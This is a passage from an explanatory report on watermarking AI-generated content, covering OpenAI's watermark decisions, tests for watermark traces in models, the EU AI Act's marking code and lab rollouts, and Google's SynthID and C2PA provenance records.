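OpenAI also worried about false positives, which add up when a detector checks a lot of text. How much they matter depends on the use. With a false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, a university system that checked a million human-written essays would wrongly flag about 30 students. If a lab ran the same test on the 2.14 billion pages of Common Crawl's August 2026 release and every page were human-written, it would discard about 64,000, a negligible loss of training data.

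OpenAI's last concern was that a watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. Even a correct detection wouldn't distinguish someone who drafted an essay and asked ChatGPT to rewrite it in fluent English from someone who did none of the work. This is different from the problem with classifiers, which may wrongly flag non-native speakers more often than others, as Dathathri and colleagues note. A watermark's errors shouldn't depend much on how well someone writes English. OpenAI's concern is a serious objection to giving teachers and employers a detector, but it matters much less if developers use one only to filter training data.

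The Journal's reporting revealed the commercial reason. In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In the same month it surveyed ChatGPT users, and 69% expected such technology to lead to false accusations. Almost 30% of the users expected to use ChatGPT less if OpenAI watermarked its text and a competing chatbot did not, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes in *4th August 2024*. The opening of the Journal's article, which OODA Loop reproduces, mentions that nearly a third of loyal users would be put off but omits the condition about a competitor.

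OpenAI was therefore asking users how they would react if it alone marked its text. The answers don't show how many users it would lose if every lab did. Some would probably still use ChatGPT less, since a student who wants to cheat has less use for any traceable chatbot, but they would have fewer alternatives. "Less" could also mean slightly less, and people often don't do what they tell surveys they will do.

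In the four-lab game, k was the same whether one lab marked or all of them did. But k might be 3 for a lab that marks alone, with 2 of those 3 units coming from customers who leave for an unmarked rival. If all four labs mark, those customers stay and k falls to 1. The lab with 40% of AI-generated text would then gain 60 from universal marking, rather than losing 20 as it would if k stayed at 3. Each lab would also have more reason to defect, because the only lab not marking would attract the others' customers. Even if all four labs marked, customers could still switch to open-weight models.

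Aaronson, who worked on the project, lists the fear of losing customers first among the reasons for OpenAI's decision. He writes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that OpenAI worried, "among other things", that customers would hate the watermark and leave for a competing model. The Journal likewise described employees as torn between transparency and the wish to attract and keep users. OpenAI's public update did not mention customers or rivals.

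Aaronson had acknowledged from the start that paraphrasing with another AI would defeat his method. But Google accepted similar technical weaknesses when it put SynthID-Text into Gemini, so these weaknesses probably weren't enough on their own to stop a release. Google took a smaller commercial risk because it gave few outsiders access to the detector, so a student using Gemini had little reason to fear that a teacher would run it. The limited access also meant that Google's watermark did little to help other labs clean their training data.

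Competition also makes a watermark less useful against cheating. Willison points out that determined cheats can switch to an unmarked model, so a lab that watermarks alone loses customers and achieves little. This argument is much weaker for training data, because the dog walker isn't trying to fool anyone and has little reason to remove a watermark. As in the four-lab game, a lab that watermarks alone and shares its detector still helps the others clean their data.

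So fear of losing customers was probably a major reason for the delay, though the evidence doesn't show that OpenAI would have released the watermark without that fear. Consistent with this, several major labs, including Anthropic, committed to marking their text in 2026, when EU rules required their rivals to do so too.

### Traces in models trained on watermarked text

A watermark can also reveal whether another model was trained on watermarked text. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that such a model picks up some of the watermark's word preferences, which anyone with the key can test for.

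The researchers had one Llama model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a watermark that favours words on a "green list". They then fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked pairs. The trace was too faint to find reliably in the second model's ordinary output, so they fed it new watermarked text and checked whether it favoured green words when predicting the next word. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was watermarked, the result was so strong that a model not trained on watermarked data would have had less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing it.

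This test requires access to the second model's probabilities, which labs seldom give their rivals. Someone who can only buy text from the model needs about 10,000 queries, and at least 10% of the fine-tuning data must be watermarked. If the first model's owner has kept the exact text that the second model trained on, 1% is enough.

The test can also give false positives, because any model given watermarked text may repeat phrases from it that contain the watermark. Before Sander and colleagues excluded these repeats, the test flagged models that had never trained on watermarked text, with p-values below 10^−30.

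The more preceding tokens the watermark uses, the weaker the trace it leaves in a second model trained on the watermarked text. With Aaronson's method and fine-tuning data that was entirely watermarked, the typical p-value was about 10^−47 for one preceding token, 10^−18 for two and 10^−3 for four. Longer sequences recur less often, so the second model has fewer chances to learn which token the key favours after them. OpenAI's prototype and Google's published experiments both used four preceding tokens, which helps hide the watermark but leaves little trace in other models. These tests scored only 30,000 tokens each, so a larger test could find weaker traces.

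Later training also weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model again on human-written text, the p-value rose from about 10^−15 to 10^−8. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that even models deliberately trained to produce a watermark lose it when fine-tuned on normal text. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) develops tests for models that have inherited only part of a watermark.

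A lab would have the best chance of detecting its watermark in a rival's model if the rival had fine-tuned the model directly on the lab's answers, because watermarked text would then make up much of the data. Detection would be harder if the rival had collected the text from the web for pretraining. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned on about 14 million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions, and any one lab's watermarked text would be a small share of those. A lab that did detect its watermark could conclude that some of its text had got past the rival's filters, but probably not how much.

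All these tests require the key. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried to detect a watermark without the key in a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A published test found no watermark in ten set-ups, although it worked on a small model with a known watermark. This is possibly because some watermarks switch off when a sequence of words repeats. If the software also counts sequences in the prompt, a test that asks the model to copy one of them measures only unmarked text.

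Desyatirikov then redesigned the test and found a shift in the Claude model's choices, but an unmarked open-weight model showed a shift of the same size. The Claude model had also refused many requests, so the result was inconclusive. Labs that agreed to mark their text would therefore need access to one another's detectors, or an auditor who holds the keys, to check that everyone complied.

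## The EU marking code and the labs' text watermarks of 2026

EU law now provides an auditor of this kind. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required companies that launch generative AI systems in the EU to mark what those systems produce. The requirement binds competing labs at the same time, which no single lab could arrange on its own. Labs that signed the EU's marking code have also agreed to give national regulators access to their marking methods and detectors on request.

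### What the law and the code require

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. Roughly, this means people can understand the detector's result, the detector seldom makes mistakes, the mark survives ordinary changes to the content, and different companies' systems work together. The law requires all this only as far as it is technically feasible, taking costs into account. The duty falls on the provider of a finished system, such as a chatbot, not on the maker of the model inside it, though at the leading labs these are usually the same company.

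Those four requirements don't specify how much marking is enough. Six independent experts wrote more detailed instructions in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), which the European Commission published on June 10, 2026. Providers must obey Article 50 whether or not they sign the code. According to the European Commission, signatories can rely on the code's measures to demonstrate compliance. Other companies have to show that their own measures are adequate, and authorities in different countries will assess them separately. Signing is therefore probably cheaper for a company that sells across the EU.

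For images, audio and video, the code requires both a signed record in the file's metadata and a watermark hidden in the content. The same applies to text in a file format that can carry metadata, such as PDF or HTML. Free-form text, the plain characters that a chatbot returns, can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but anything over 200 tokens (about 150 English words) must be watermarked, even though the watermark will be less reliable in a text just over that length than in a long article.

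An AI tool that exports a finished web page would therefore have to sign the page and watermark its text. If a dog walker instead copies two paragraphs from a chatbot into her existing site, her page gets only the watermark, or possibly nothing if the text is under 200 tokens. Visokay and colleagues' estimate of AI-generated text on the web included pages as short as about 80 words, so some of the pages they counted would fall below that threshold.

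Some critics argue that a watermark must make text worse because it influences the choice of words. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token limit with major providers, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). Google's trial on 20 million Gemini responses supports her claim about quality, at least as users perceive it.

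Signatories of the code also agree to preserve existing metadata marks, where feasible, when users feed marked files into their systems. They must prohibit tampering with such marks in their terms of use, and they may not sell or advertise tools for getting around marks. The duty to preserve existing marks does not cover another lab's text watermark. If Claude translates an article written by ChatGPT, the translation carries Claude's watermark, as Anthropic confirms, but has probably lost OpenAI's. This hardly matters to a developer cleaning a training set, who mainly needs to know whether a model generated the text, not which one.

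Each signatory must offer a free detector, and the general public must be able to use it if they may encounter the content. Because a weak text detector can mislead people, the code lets labs restrict detection of free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, educators and civil society groups. These experts get unlimited free checks. The restriction is meant to end once more reliable text detectors are in use.

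Most readers therefore cannot check text for themselves. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls this "Machine-Only Transparency", meaning that a company can comply in full while the person looking at the content learns nothing from the mark. Article 50 contains a separate duty to tell readers about AI-generated text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, this duty generally covers only published text that informs the public on certain topics of public interest, and not text that a person has genuinely reviewed and taken legal responsibility for, so it is unlikely to cover a price list for dog walking.

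### The deadlines and the signatories

Systems already on the EU market before August 2 had until December 2 to comply, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Now that this grace period has ended, their providers also risk fines of up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how many older systems met the deadline, because detecting a text watermark without the key is unreliable. But an autumn version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists which of its models have text watermarks in Anthropic's own products, text watermarks in output sold through cloud partners, and signed records in files. Four older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, had only one of the three. Another, Sonnet 4.6, did not reliably carry the watermark when customers changed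 certain settings. Anthropic was still adding marks to older models at the time.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), and 266 had by November 18. Only 103 signed the section for providers, and they include a provincial council and many small companies. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much AI-generated text the code covers, which depends mostly on a few large labs. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed, but Amazon, Apple, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

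The missing companies still have to obey Article 50 if they offer generative systems in the EU, and their absence doesn't show that they leave output unmarked or necessarily that they dislike EU codes. The European Commission lists Amazon as a signatory of an earlier code for general-purpose AI models, and xAI signed that code's safety and security chapter. Meta isn't on the earlier list but signed the marking code.

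### How the labs have introduced text watermarks

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to the same law quite differently.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text from its own products | Marked worldwide for supported models | Marked for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU |
| Text that other companies generate through its API | Marked worldwide for supported models | Unmarked unless the customer turns marking on, for selected models |
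| Text sold through cloud partners | Marked for most supported models | In preparation as of October |
| Access to the text detector | Eligible organisations, and businesses that must check their own Claude output | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

*The two labs' published plans and rollouts, August to November 2026.*

Anthropic says it applies its watermark everywhere because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region". It adds the watermark as the model generates text, so the text carries it whichever product a customer uses. But Anthropic says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so it hasn't promised to mark text worldwide permanently.

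OpenAI announced its plan on October 5. Its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with significant limitations. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and wanted to learn from the regional rollout. OpenAI had held back its earlier watermark for years, but it started marking text in the EU, where the law required it.

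The API default may matter more for the web than the rule for ChatGPT. Copywriting tools and website builders reach a lab's models through its API, and their customers publish much of what the models write. The maker of a tool that serves the EU is likely to be a provider under Article 50, which gives it a reason to turn the watermark on. A toolmaker that sells only in the United States has no such reason under EU law, and some of its customers may prefer unmarked text.

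Google was ahead on text because it had already put SynthID-Text into Gemini. It signed the code on July 24, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, presents the signing as a continuation of the company's work on SynthID and signed metadata. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral made the same commitments, including a watermark for free-form text, when they signed the provider section. But signing doesn't require a lab to mark text outside the EU, so it is unclear whether they will follow Anthropic or OpenAI.

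### What OpenAI's watermark can detect

OpenAI calls its new watermark textGrain. Rijo reports the company's own test results, with the detector set to wrongly flag about 1% of unmarked text. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where a model has less freedom in its choice of words. Detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

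OpenAI also reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but gave no figures for this comparison. The published results are much weaker than the 99.9% effectiveness that the Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI's earlier watermark. The two sets of results may describe passages of very different lengths, so the gap doesn't show that the technology has got worse.

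A 1% false positive rate is far too high for accusing people, and more than 300 times the rate of 3 in 100,000 that the green-list researchers used. OpenAI could make its detector stricter, but it would miss more marked text, and the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much more.

Suppose detector scores follow a bell curve, with the same spread for marked and unmarked text. To flag only 1% of unmarked text, the threshold must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average unmarked score. If 80% of marked 200-token passages score above this threshold, the average marked passage must score another 0.84 standard deviations higher, at 3.17. Lowering the false positive rate to 3 in 100,000 raises the threshold to 4, which only about 20% of marked 200-token passages would reach. For 400 tokens, the same calculation gives about 49%. Real scores won't follow the curve exactly, but the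 drop is large enough to explain why OpenAI would hesitate to give every teacher a detector.

A developer filtering a training crawl can accept this rate, as long as the lost pages aren't concentrated in a rare language or subject. Missed detections are the greater problem, because the filter would let through one in five marked passages of 200 tokens, and most of the ones people had heavily edited.

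### Finding the right detector

Each lab's detector recognises only that lab's watermark. Anthropic notes that its key can't identify text from another AI, even if that AI also uses a watermark. A developer who finds a page of unknown origin would have to try every lab's detector, and the false positives would add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human text, and their mistakes are independent, about 10% of human pages (1 − 0.99^10) would get at least one false flag.

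Measure 3.4 of the code addresses part of this problem by requiring signatories to make their detectors interoperable by February 2, 2027. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries, so that one service can pass a text to the relevant detectors and interpret the results. They can also put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies which detector to use. Alternatively, they may form a consortium, open to all signatories, with a shared detector, or use another equally effective solution.

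These options would affect training data differently. A standard query method would save effort, but developers would still need each lab's permission to use its detector. A signpost that anyone can read would be far more useful to a developer, because finding one would show that the text probably came from a particular lab's system. But a signpost in plain text is difficult to make, for the same reason that free-form text can't carry metadata. It would also let anyone trace the text, so labs that worry about losing customers might prefer one of the other options.

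### Text from outside the EU

OpenAI's watermark depends on region, but web crawls mix text from different regions. An article written with ChatGPT in Ohio can appear in the same crawl as one from Ireland, and only the Irish one might carry a mark. The four-lab game shows how this changes the incentives. Suppose a fifth of each lab's text comes from the EU, marking costs 2 units per percentage point, and all four labs can use one another's detectors.

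| Lab's share of AI text | All mark everywhere | All mark only in the EU | The 20% lab marks everywhere, the others only in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +20 | +4 | +20 |
| 30% | +40 | +8 | +24 |
| 20% | +60 | +12 | −4 |
| 10% | +80 | +16 | +32 |

*Gain or loss to each lab, compared with a world where nobody marks. The figures are made up, as in the original game.*

If enforcement works, the law solves the problem for the fifth of the text that it covers. For the rest, each lab faces the same choice as before. The 20% lab loses 16 units by marking everywhere instead of only in the EU, while each of its rivals gains 16. Anthropic is in a similar position, except that limiting the watermark by region would apparently also be a burden. If that burden eases, the game implies that Anthropic will also stop marking text outside the EU, unless its customers don't mind the watermark or other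 countries require one.

If a lab that ignored the EU law had a one in ten chance of paying the maximum fine of 3% of turnover, its expected fine would be 0.3% of turnover. That is small next to the loss of customers that OpenAI's 2023 survey suggested. In the survey question, however, a rival's text was unmarked, and every major rival in the EU now has the same duty to mark its text. The law may therefore work more by removing the unmarked alternative than by threatening a fine.

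China's marking rules took effect before the EU's. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 1, 2025, require both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. For text, the visible label can be a short notice at the start or end. A crawler could find this notice without a key, so it is more convenient than a watermark for filtering training data. But the notice is lost when someone copies only the paragraphs they need, and a service may supply text without the visible label to users who request it and accept responsibility for labelling the text themselves.

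California's AI Transparency Act took effect at the same time as Article 50, as Barnes & Thornburg point out, but it covers images, video and audio, not text. It therefore leaves the main gap open and gives OpenAI no reason to extend textGrain to its users in California. Providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure in the content the law covers and offer the public a free tool that detects it. The law is stricter than the EU code on licensed systems, because a provider that learns a licensee has disabled the disclosure must revoke the licence within 96 hours.

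### Open-weight models

Article 50 also applies to open-source developers. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright*, a guide for volunteers who contribute to its free software, calls Article 50 the provision most relevant to them. A company that builds a chatbot on an open-weight model and offers it in the EU has to mark the chatbot's text, whoever made the model. But people who run such a model on their own computers can choose whether to mark its text, and a regulator would have difficulty finding them.

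The code requires fairly little of the model's maker. It encourages but does not require makers to build a watermark into the model's generation process, so that companies using the model don't have to add their own. Commercial signatories must forbid people to remove metadata marks. Signatories that publish free and open-source releases need only say in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. A stricter rule would have restricted what people may do with open-source software, which is hard to reconcile with the licences.

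OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, according to Rijo, and this should make it cheaper for smaller companies to mark their text. But the release does nothing about users who don't want their text marked. Some of them will probably move to open-weight models as more commercial chatbots add watermarks, and the labs they leave will have paid for marking without making it easier to sort AI text from human text on the web. Several prominent makers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, haven't signed the code.

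Incomplete marking could still be worthwhile for labs, because the collapse experiments suggest that harm grows with the square of the synthetic share. If 24% of the pages in a crawl contain AI-generated text and half of those carry a watermark, a filter that catches 80% of the marked pages and wrongly discards 1% of the human ones would reduce the AI-generated share to about 16%. Under the square rule, the harm would fall by more than half, even though three fifths of the AI-generated pages remained. This assumes that unmarked pages do no more harm than marked ones, which may be wrong if people who avoid watermarks also produce more spam.

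Marking also does nothing for text already online. If a fifth of crawled pages disappear each year, about a third of the AI-generated pages in the August 2026 crawl will still be online after five years, without a detectable watermark. The law's benefits will therefore build up slowly, while the labs have to pay for marking from the start.

### Whether labs may use one another's detectors

The drafters wanted to protect people from deception, and none of the code's stated objectives concerns training data. Their list of experts who may use a restricted text detector reflects this and doesn't name rival labs. The code introduces the list with "including", so a lab could argue that it too has a legitimate need. But the lab couldn't count on the unlimited free checks that the named groups receive, and it would need billions of checks to filter a web crawl. The detector's owner could also justify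 a limit on security grounds, since the code encourages rate limits as a defence against misuse.

Anthropic has opened its text detector to most of the groups named in the code, and to businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI considers applications for access case by case. It is unclear whether either policy would let a competitor filter a web crawl.

Without shared detectors, the law could leave the labs worse off than if none of them marked their text. If all four labs in the game mark their text but each can detect only its own, each saves no more than it would by marking alone, so at a marking cost of 2 units per point every lab loses. If customers cannot switch to a rival that doesn't mark its text, and the cost falls to 1 unit, the labs just break even. Regulators, journalists and researchers would still benefit, as the drafters intended, but the labs' training data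 would be no cleaner than if each had kept a private record of its own output.

Some of the code's rules would make sharing easier. A lab might hesitate to send its crawl to a competitor's detector, because the pages would reveal what it was training on. The code requires detectors that run as a service to delete submitted content immediately, and generally bars their owners from using it for anything else. Labs may also provide detectors as software that people run themselves. This would be far more practical for checking billions of pages, but anyone who extracted the key from the software could forge the watermark.

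A research group with free, unlimited access could also check pages for everyone. Common Crawl already distributes quality labels alongside its archive, and a university could in principle add a label for pages that carry a lab's watermark. Anyone training on the archive could then leave those pages out, including developers who don't mark their own output. The code doesn't settle whether a lab would have to allow this. A lab that wanted to keep its customers' text hard to trace could object that published labels give the public the results the restriction was meant to withhold.

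## SynthID: one lab's watermark used by its rivals

Google DeepMind built SynthID for Google's own products, and OpenAI and Nvidia now add the watermark to images, audio or video that their models generate. This is the closest thing to a voluntary watermarking coalition so far, although Google owns the technology. This arrangement doesn't extend to text, where OpenAI uses its own watermark instead of Google's SynthID-Text.

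### How SynthID marks a picture

Suppose a dog walker illustrates her website with a picture from ChatGPT. The file's metadata records its origin, but her website builder may remove the metadata when it resizes the picture. A screenshot loses the metadata too, but a watermark in the pixels stays with the picture in both cases.

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe a system of two neural networks. An encoder slightly changes the pixels of a finished image, and a decoder gives any image a score for whether it carries the mark. During training, the decoder sees marked and unmarked images after random changes such as cropping, rotation and compression. If f is the encoder, g the decoder, x an image and τ a random change, training minimises the average of:

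loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked)

The loss grows when the decoder misses a mark or reports one that isn't there. A limit on the difference between the original, x, and the marked version, f(x), keeps the mark invisible. The decoder receives only altered copies, so the encoder has to learn patterns that survive the alterations.

A much simpler watermark shows why cropping needn't destroy the signal. It raises or lowers the brightness of each pixel in a 512 × 512 image by one level out of 256, following a secret random pattern. A detector multiplies each pixel's brightness, relative to the image's average, by the pattern's +1 or −1 and adds up the results. The mark contributes 1 per pixel, or about 262,000 in total. If brightness has a standard deviation of 50, the picture adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 × 512, or 25,600, so the mark stands out by about 10 standard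 deviations. Cropping away three quarters of the picture leaves a quarter of the signal and half of the noise, so the mark still stands out by about 5 standard deviations.

This simple detector would need the crop's original position in the pattern. SynthID's decoder is trained to handle such shifts. Its encoder also fits the mark to each image, which makes the mark harder to copy to another image.

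The watermark can also carry a hidden message, or payload, which can distinguish the companies that use the system. In the version for partners, the payload is 136 bits long. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any model, including a rival's. A text watermark is harder to share with other companies because it has to be added while the model is generating the text.

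SynthID puts its audio watermark in the sound wave itself. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining SynthID* that it watermarks video frame by frame and the soundtrack separately, so a check may find a watermark in ten seconds of sound and none in the picture.

### Published error rates

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version for partners, on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of everyday changes. They set the threshold so that the decoder wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked images. The best competitor overall was WAM, a watermark from Meta.

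| Change to the marked image | SynthID-O | WAM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| All kinds, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All kinds, at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several changes combined, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

*Share of marked images detected.*

These rates are far better than those OpenAI reported for its text watermark, partly because a picture has hundreds of thousands of pixels to adjust, while a 200-token passage offers at most 200 choices.

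But Google ran the test itself, and the test covered everyday changes, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and aim to make attacks difficult. They give no rates for audio or video. The public detector has no published rates either, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, though its FAQ says it can very rarely flag an unmarked file.

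### From Google's products to its rivals'

Google launched SynthID in August 2023 for some customers of its image generator Imagen. Kohli (2025) announced in *SynthID Detector* that Nvidia, an early outside partner, was using the watermark on videos from a preview of its Cosmos models.

OpenAI followed on May 19, 2026, adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and extended it to audio on July 31. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that metadata carries more detail than a watermark but is easily lost, so the company uses both. OpenAI had earlier announced an invisible watermark for its DALL·E 3 images, but Gowal and colleagues noted in October 2025 that the company hadn't released one.

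On the same day in May, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) named two more adopters, the voice company ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao. In June, Apple (2026) said that photos edited with its Apple Intelligence features would carry SynthID. Apple is a less independent adopter than OpenAI because it had already agreed to build its next models on Gemini, according to a joint statement from the two companies in January (Google, 2026).

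Google opened its detector to everyone on October 7. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao among the partners whose media the detector recognises, with Apple coming "soon". ElevenLabs isn't on the list, although Massin named it as a partner in July.

Google's count of marked images and videos rose from more than 100 billion in May to more than 180 billion in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. That is an increase of very roughly 570 million a day. The total for marked audio reached 240,000 years. Google's search engine, Gemini app and Chrome browser receive just over a million requests a day to check for the watermark, or about one for every several hundred newly marked images and videos. Gowal and colleagues had expected decoders to run far more often than encoders, because decoders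 would check most of what people share on the web. Public use of the detector is far below that level, but Google hasn't said how often it runs the decoder for its own purposes.

### Who can run the detector

The new portal can detect more than one company's marks, a big advantage over the older tools. The Gemini app recognises only Google's marks and OpenAI's website only OpenAI's, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Google also offers businesses an AI Content Detection API. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) lists Shutterstock, Snap and Canva among the first testers.

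| Tool | What it recognises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's portal | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Sign-in, daily limits, no bulk checks by software |
| Gemini app | SynthID marks from Google only | About 10 images a day |
| OpenAI's website and API | Signals from OpenAI only | Organisations can apply for higher API limits |
| Google's detection API | AI-generated images from Google and other companies | Private preview, by application |

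*Ways to check images, autumn 2026.*

The last tool works differently from the others. Google Cloud's *Detect AI-generated images* describes models that analyse pixel artifacts and noise patterns and return a probability, as a classifier does. It warns of false positives and false negatives but gives no error rates, and it tells customers not to remove content based on the result alone.

None of these tools lets an outside developer filter a training crawl for every partner's watermarks. At the Gemini app's limit of 10 images a day, checking a billion images would take about 270,000 years. Such limits make the watermark harder to attack, but they also mean that Google is probably the only company that could remove all the partners' output from a large image collection.

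The four-lab game shows how lopsided this could be. Suppose all four labs mark their images at a cost of 0.5 units per percentage point, and each can detect at least its own marks.

| Lab's share of AI images | Every lab can scan for all marks | Only the 40% lab can |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +80 | +80 |
| 30% | +85 | +15 |
| 20% | +90 | +10 |
| 10% | +95 | +5 |

*Gain or loss to each lab, compared with a world where nobody marks. The figures are made up.*

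Every lab still gains, so it makes sense for the smaller ones to join. But Google, which owns the detector, gets most of the benefit, so a lab that cares about its position relative to Google might prefer that no lab used watermarks.

### Keys, terms and exit

Gowal and colleagues describe an arrangement in which another company gets both the encoder and the decoder as a service. That company may have access to secret values and can open detection to its own users. OpenAI's tool fits this description, but neither Google nor OpenAI said in its announcement who holds the secrets behind OpenAI's marks. The announcements also don't cover whether OpenAI runs the encoder itself or sends its images to Google for marking. If it sends them, Google could see what its rival's customers are making.

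The commercial terms are also unclear. Google DeepMind's 2025 web page *SynthID* invites companies around the world to become partners but mentions no fee, admission rule or exit terms. Google presumably decides who joins. Users of the long-lived commons that Ostrom studied had a say in the rules and a way to settle disputes. Nothing published gives SynthID's partners either, though their contracts may offer some protection.

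OpenAI could fairly easily stop adding SynthID to new images, because the encoder runs after generation and is simple to switch off. OpenAI has also kept its metadata and developed its own text watermark. Images already on the web are a bigger problem because their marks can be read only with a matching decoder. If the partnership ended, OpenAI would need a continuing licence, or Google would have to be willing to keep detecting OpenAI's images.

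Google's own customers have already had trouble of this kind. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small game asked whether the text he bought from Google was watermarked, because he needed to document this under EU law. A reply on Google's behalf said no, and a later one said yes. Google offers no public tool for checking such text, so he had to rely on what Google told him.

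A shared watermark also gives attackers one target instead of several. If someone finds a reliable way to remove SynthID, it may work on every partner's images. Google can update the decoder, but it can't change the marks in images already published. Each new partner that holds marked and unmarked copies of the same pictures adds to the risk, because comparing them makes the mark easier to work out. Attackers could also forge the mark, adding it to a genuine photograph to discredit it.

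But the partners get a tested watermark without developing one. Anyone checking a picture also needs only one test instead of one per company, which saves computing and keeps errors from accumulating across tests. Sharing a watermark should also help the partners meet the EU code's interoperability deadline in February 2027. These benefits probably outweigh the risks for OpenAI, which can leave and still has its metadata. A small company with no alternative would be more exposed.

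### Why Google lends its watermark

One explanation is that a search company has more to lose from a polluted web than a lab that only trains models. In the game, suppose the search company loses 3 units, instead of 1, for each percentage point of output that is unmarked, and marking a point costs 2. A rival with 30% of the output won't mark alone. But the search company gains 90 if that rival marks, so it could pay the rival's whole cost of 60 and still gain 30. Giving the technology away would be a cheap way to get the same result.

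The evidence for this motive is weak. Gowal and colleagues list web search, scraping and the creation of training data among the places where they expect decoders to run. Google has also put checks into Search, but these let users ask about a particular picture and don't show that Google uses the marks to rank or filter pages. Google's handling of text is evidence against the motive. It published the software for SynthID-Text, but developers who use it manage their own keys, so Google can't read their marks. A company mainly worried about its search index would probably have wanted to read them, since so much of the web is text.

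Regulation is a better-supported explanation. Indicator, a publication that tracks AI labels, describes a "grand bargain" in which developers may build general-purpose AI tools if they invest in transparency. Google launched SynthID five weeks after several technology companies made pledges on provenance at the White House. Massin listed the SynthID partners in the same post that announced Google's signature of the EU code, and OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) cites the company's use of SynthID as part of its support for that code. If regulators want watermarks that work across companies, Google would naturally prefer the shared watermark to be SynthID.

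Checking content can also bring in revenue. SecurityBrief US expects media authentication to become part of what cloud providers sell to companies that handle a lot of content. Google has to mark its own images anyway, so letting rivals use the encoder probably costs it little extra. None of these motives therefore has to be very strong.

### What the detector misses

A SynthID check won't find a watermark in a file from a company that hasn't adopted SynthID. Meta, for example, has its own checker for its Muse Image models, and Constantin cites a Reuters finding that this checker missed some of Meta's images after cropping. Most open-weight image models don't use SynthID either, and files generated before their maker adopted it also lack the watermark.

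Some of the partners' output also goes undetected. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that very simple pictures and small edits may not carry a detectable mark. The same help page tells users that if the Gemini app finds no mark, Google's AI didn't create or edit the file. This is too strong, because the page also says that enough alterations can defeat detection. OpenAI is more careful and lists compression, cropping and very short audio clips among the reasons its tool may find nothing.

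In August, Google began letting users remove the visible watermark from generated media, leaving only the invisible one (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). People who don't check for the invisible watermark may see no sign that AI generated the media.

A positive result can also mislead, because it covers both generated and edited media. Google's sample result reads that a video "was made or edited with Google AI". Once Apple's marks are common, a family photograph with a slightly changed camera angle could get the same result as a picture of people who never existed. A training filter that discarded every marked image would then lose many real photographs. To keep them, a developer would need to know what the software changed, which would require the file's metadata to survive.

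## C2PA: signed records of where a file came from

Most labs and camera makers that attach signed metadata to their files follow the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A C2PA record, which users see as "Content Credentials", can list where a file came from and what people or software later did to it. Anyone can read the record without a secret key or the signer's permission. That could make it more useful than a watermark to a developer cleaning a training set, although it is much easier to lose.

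### One photograph, from camera to reader

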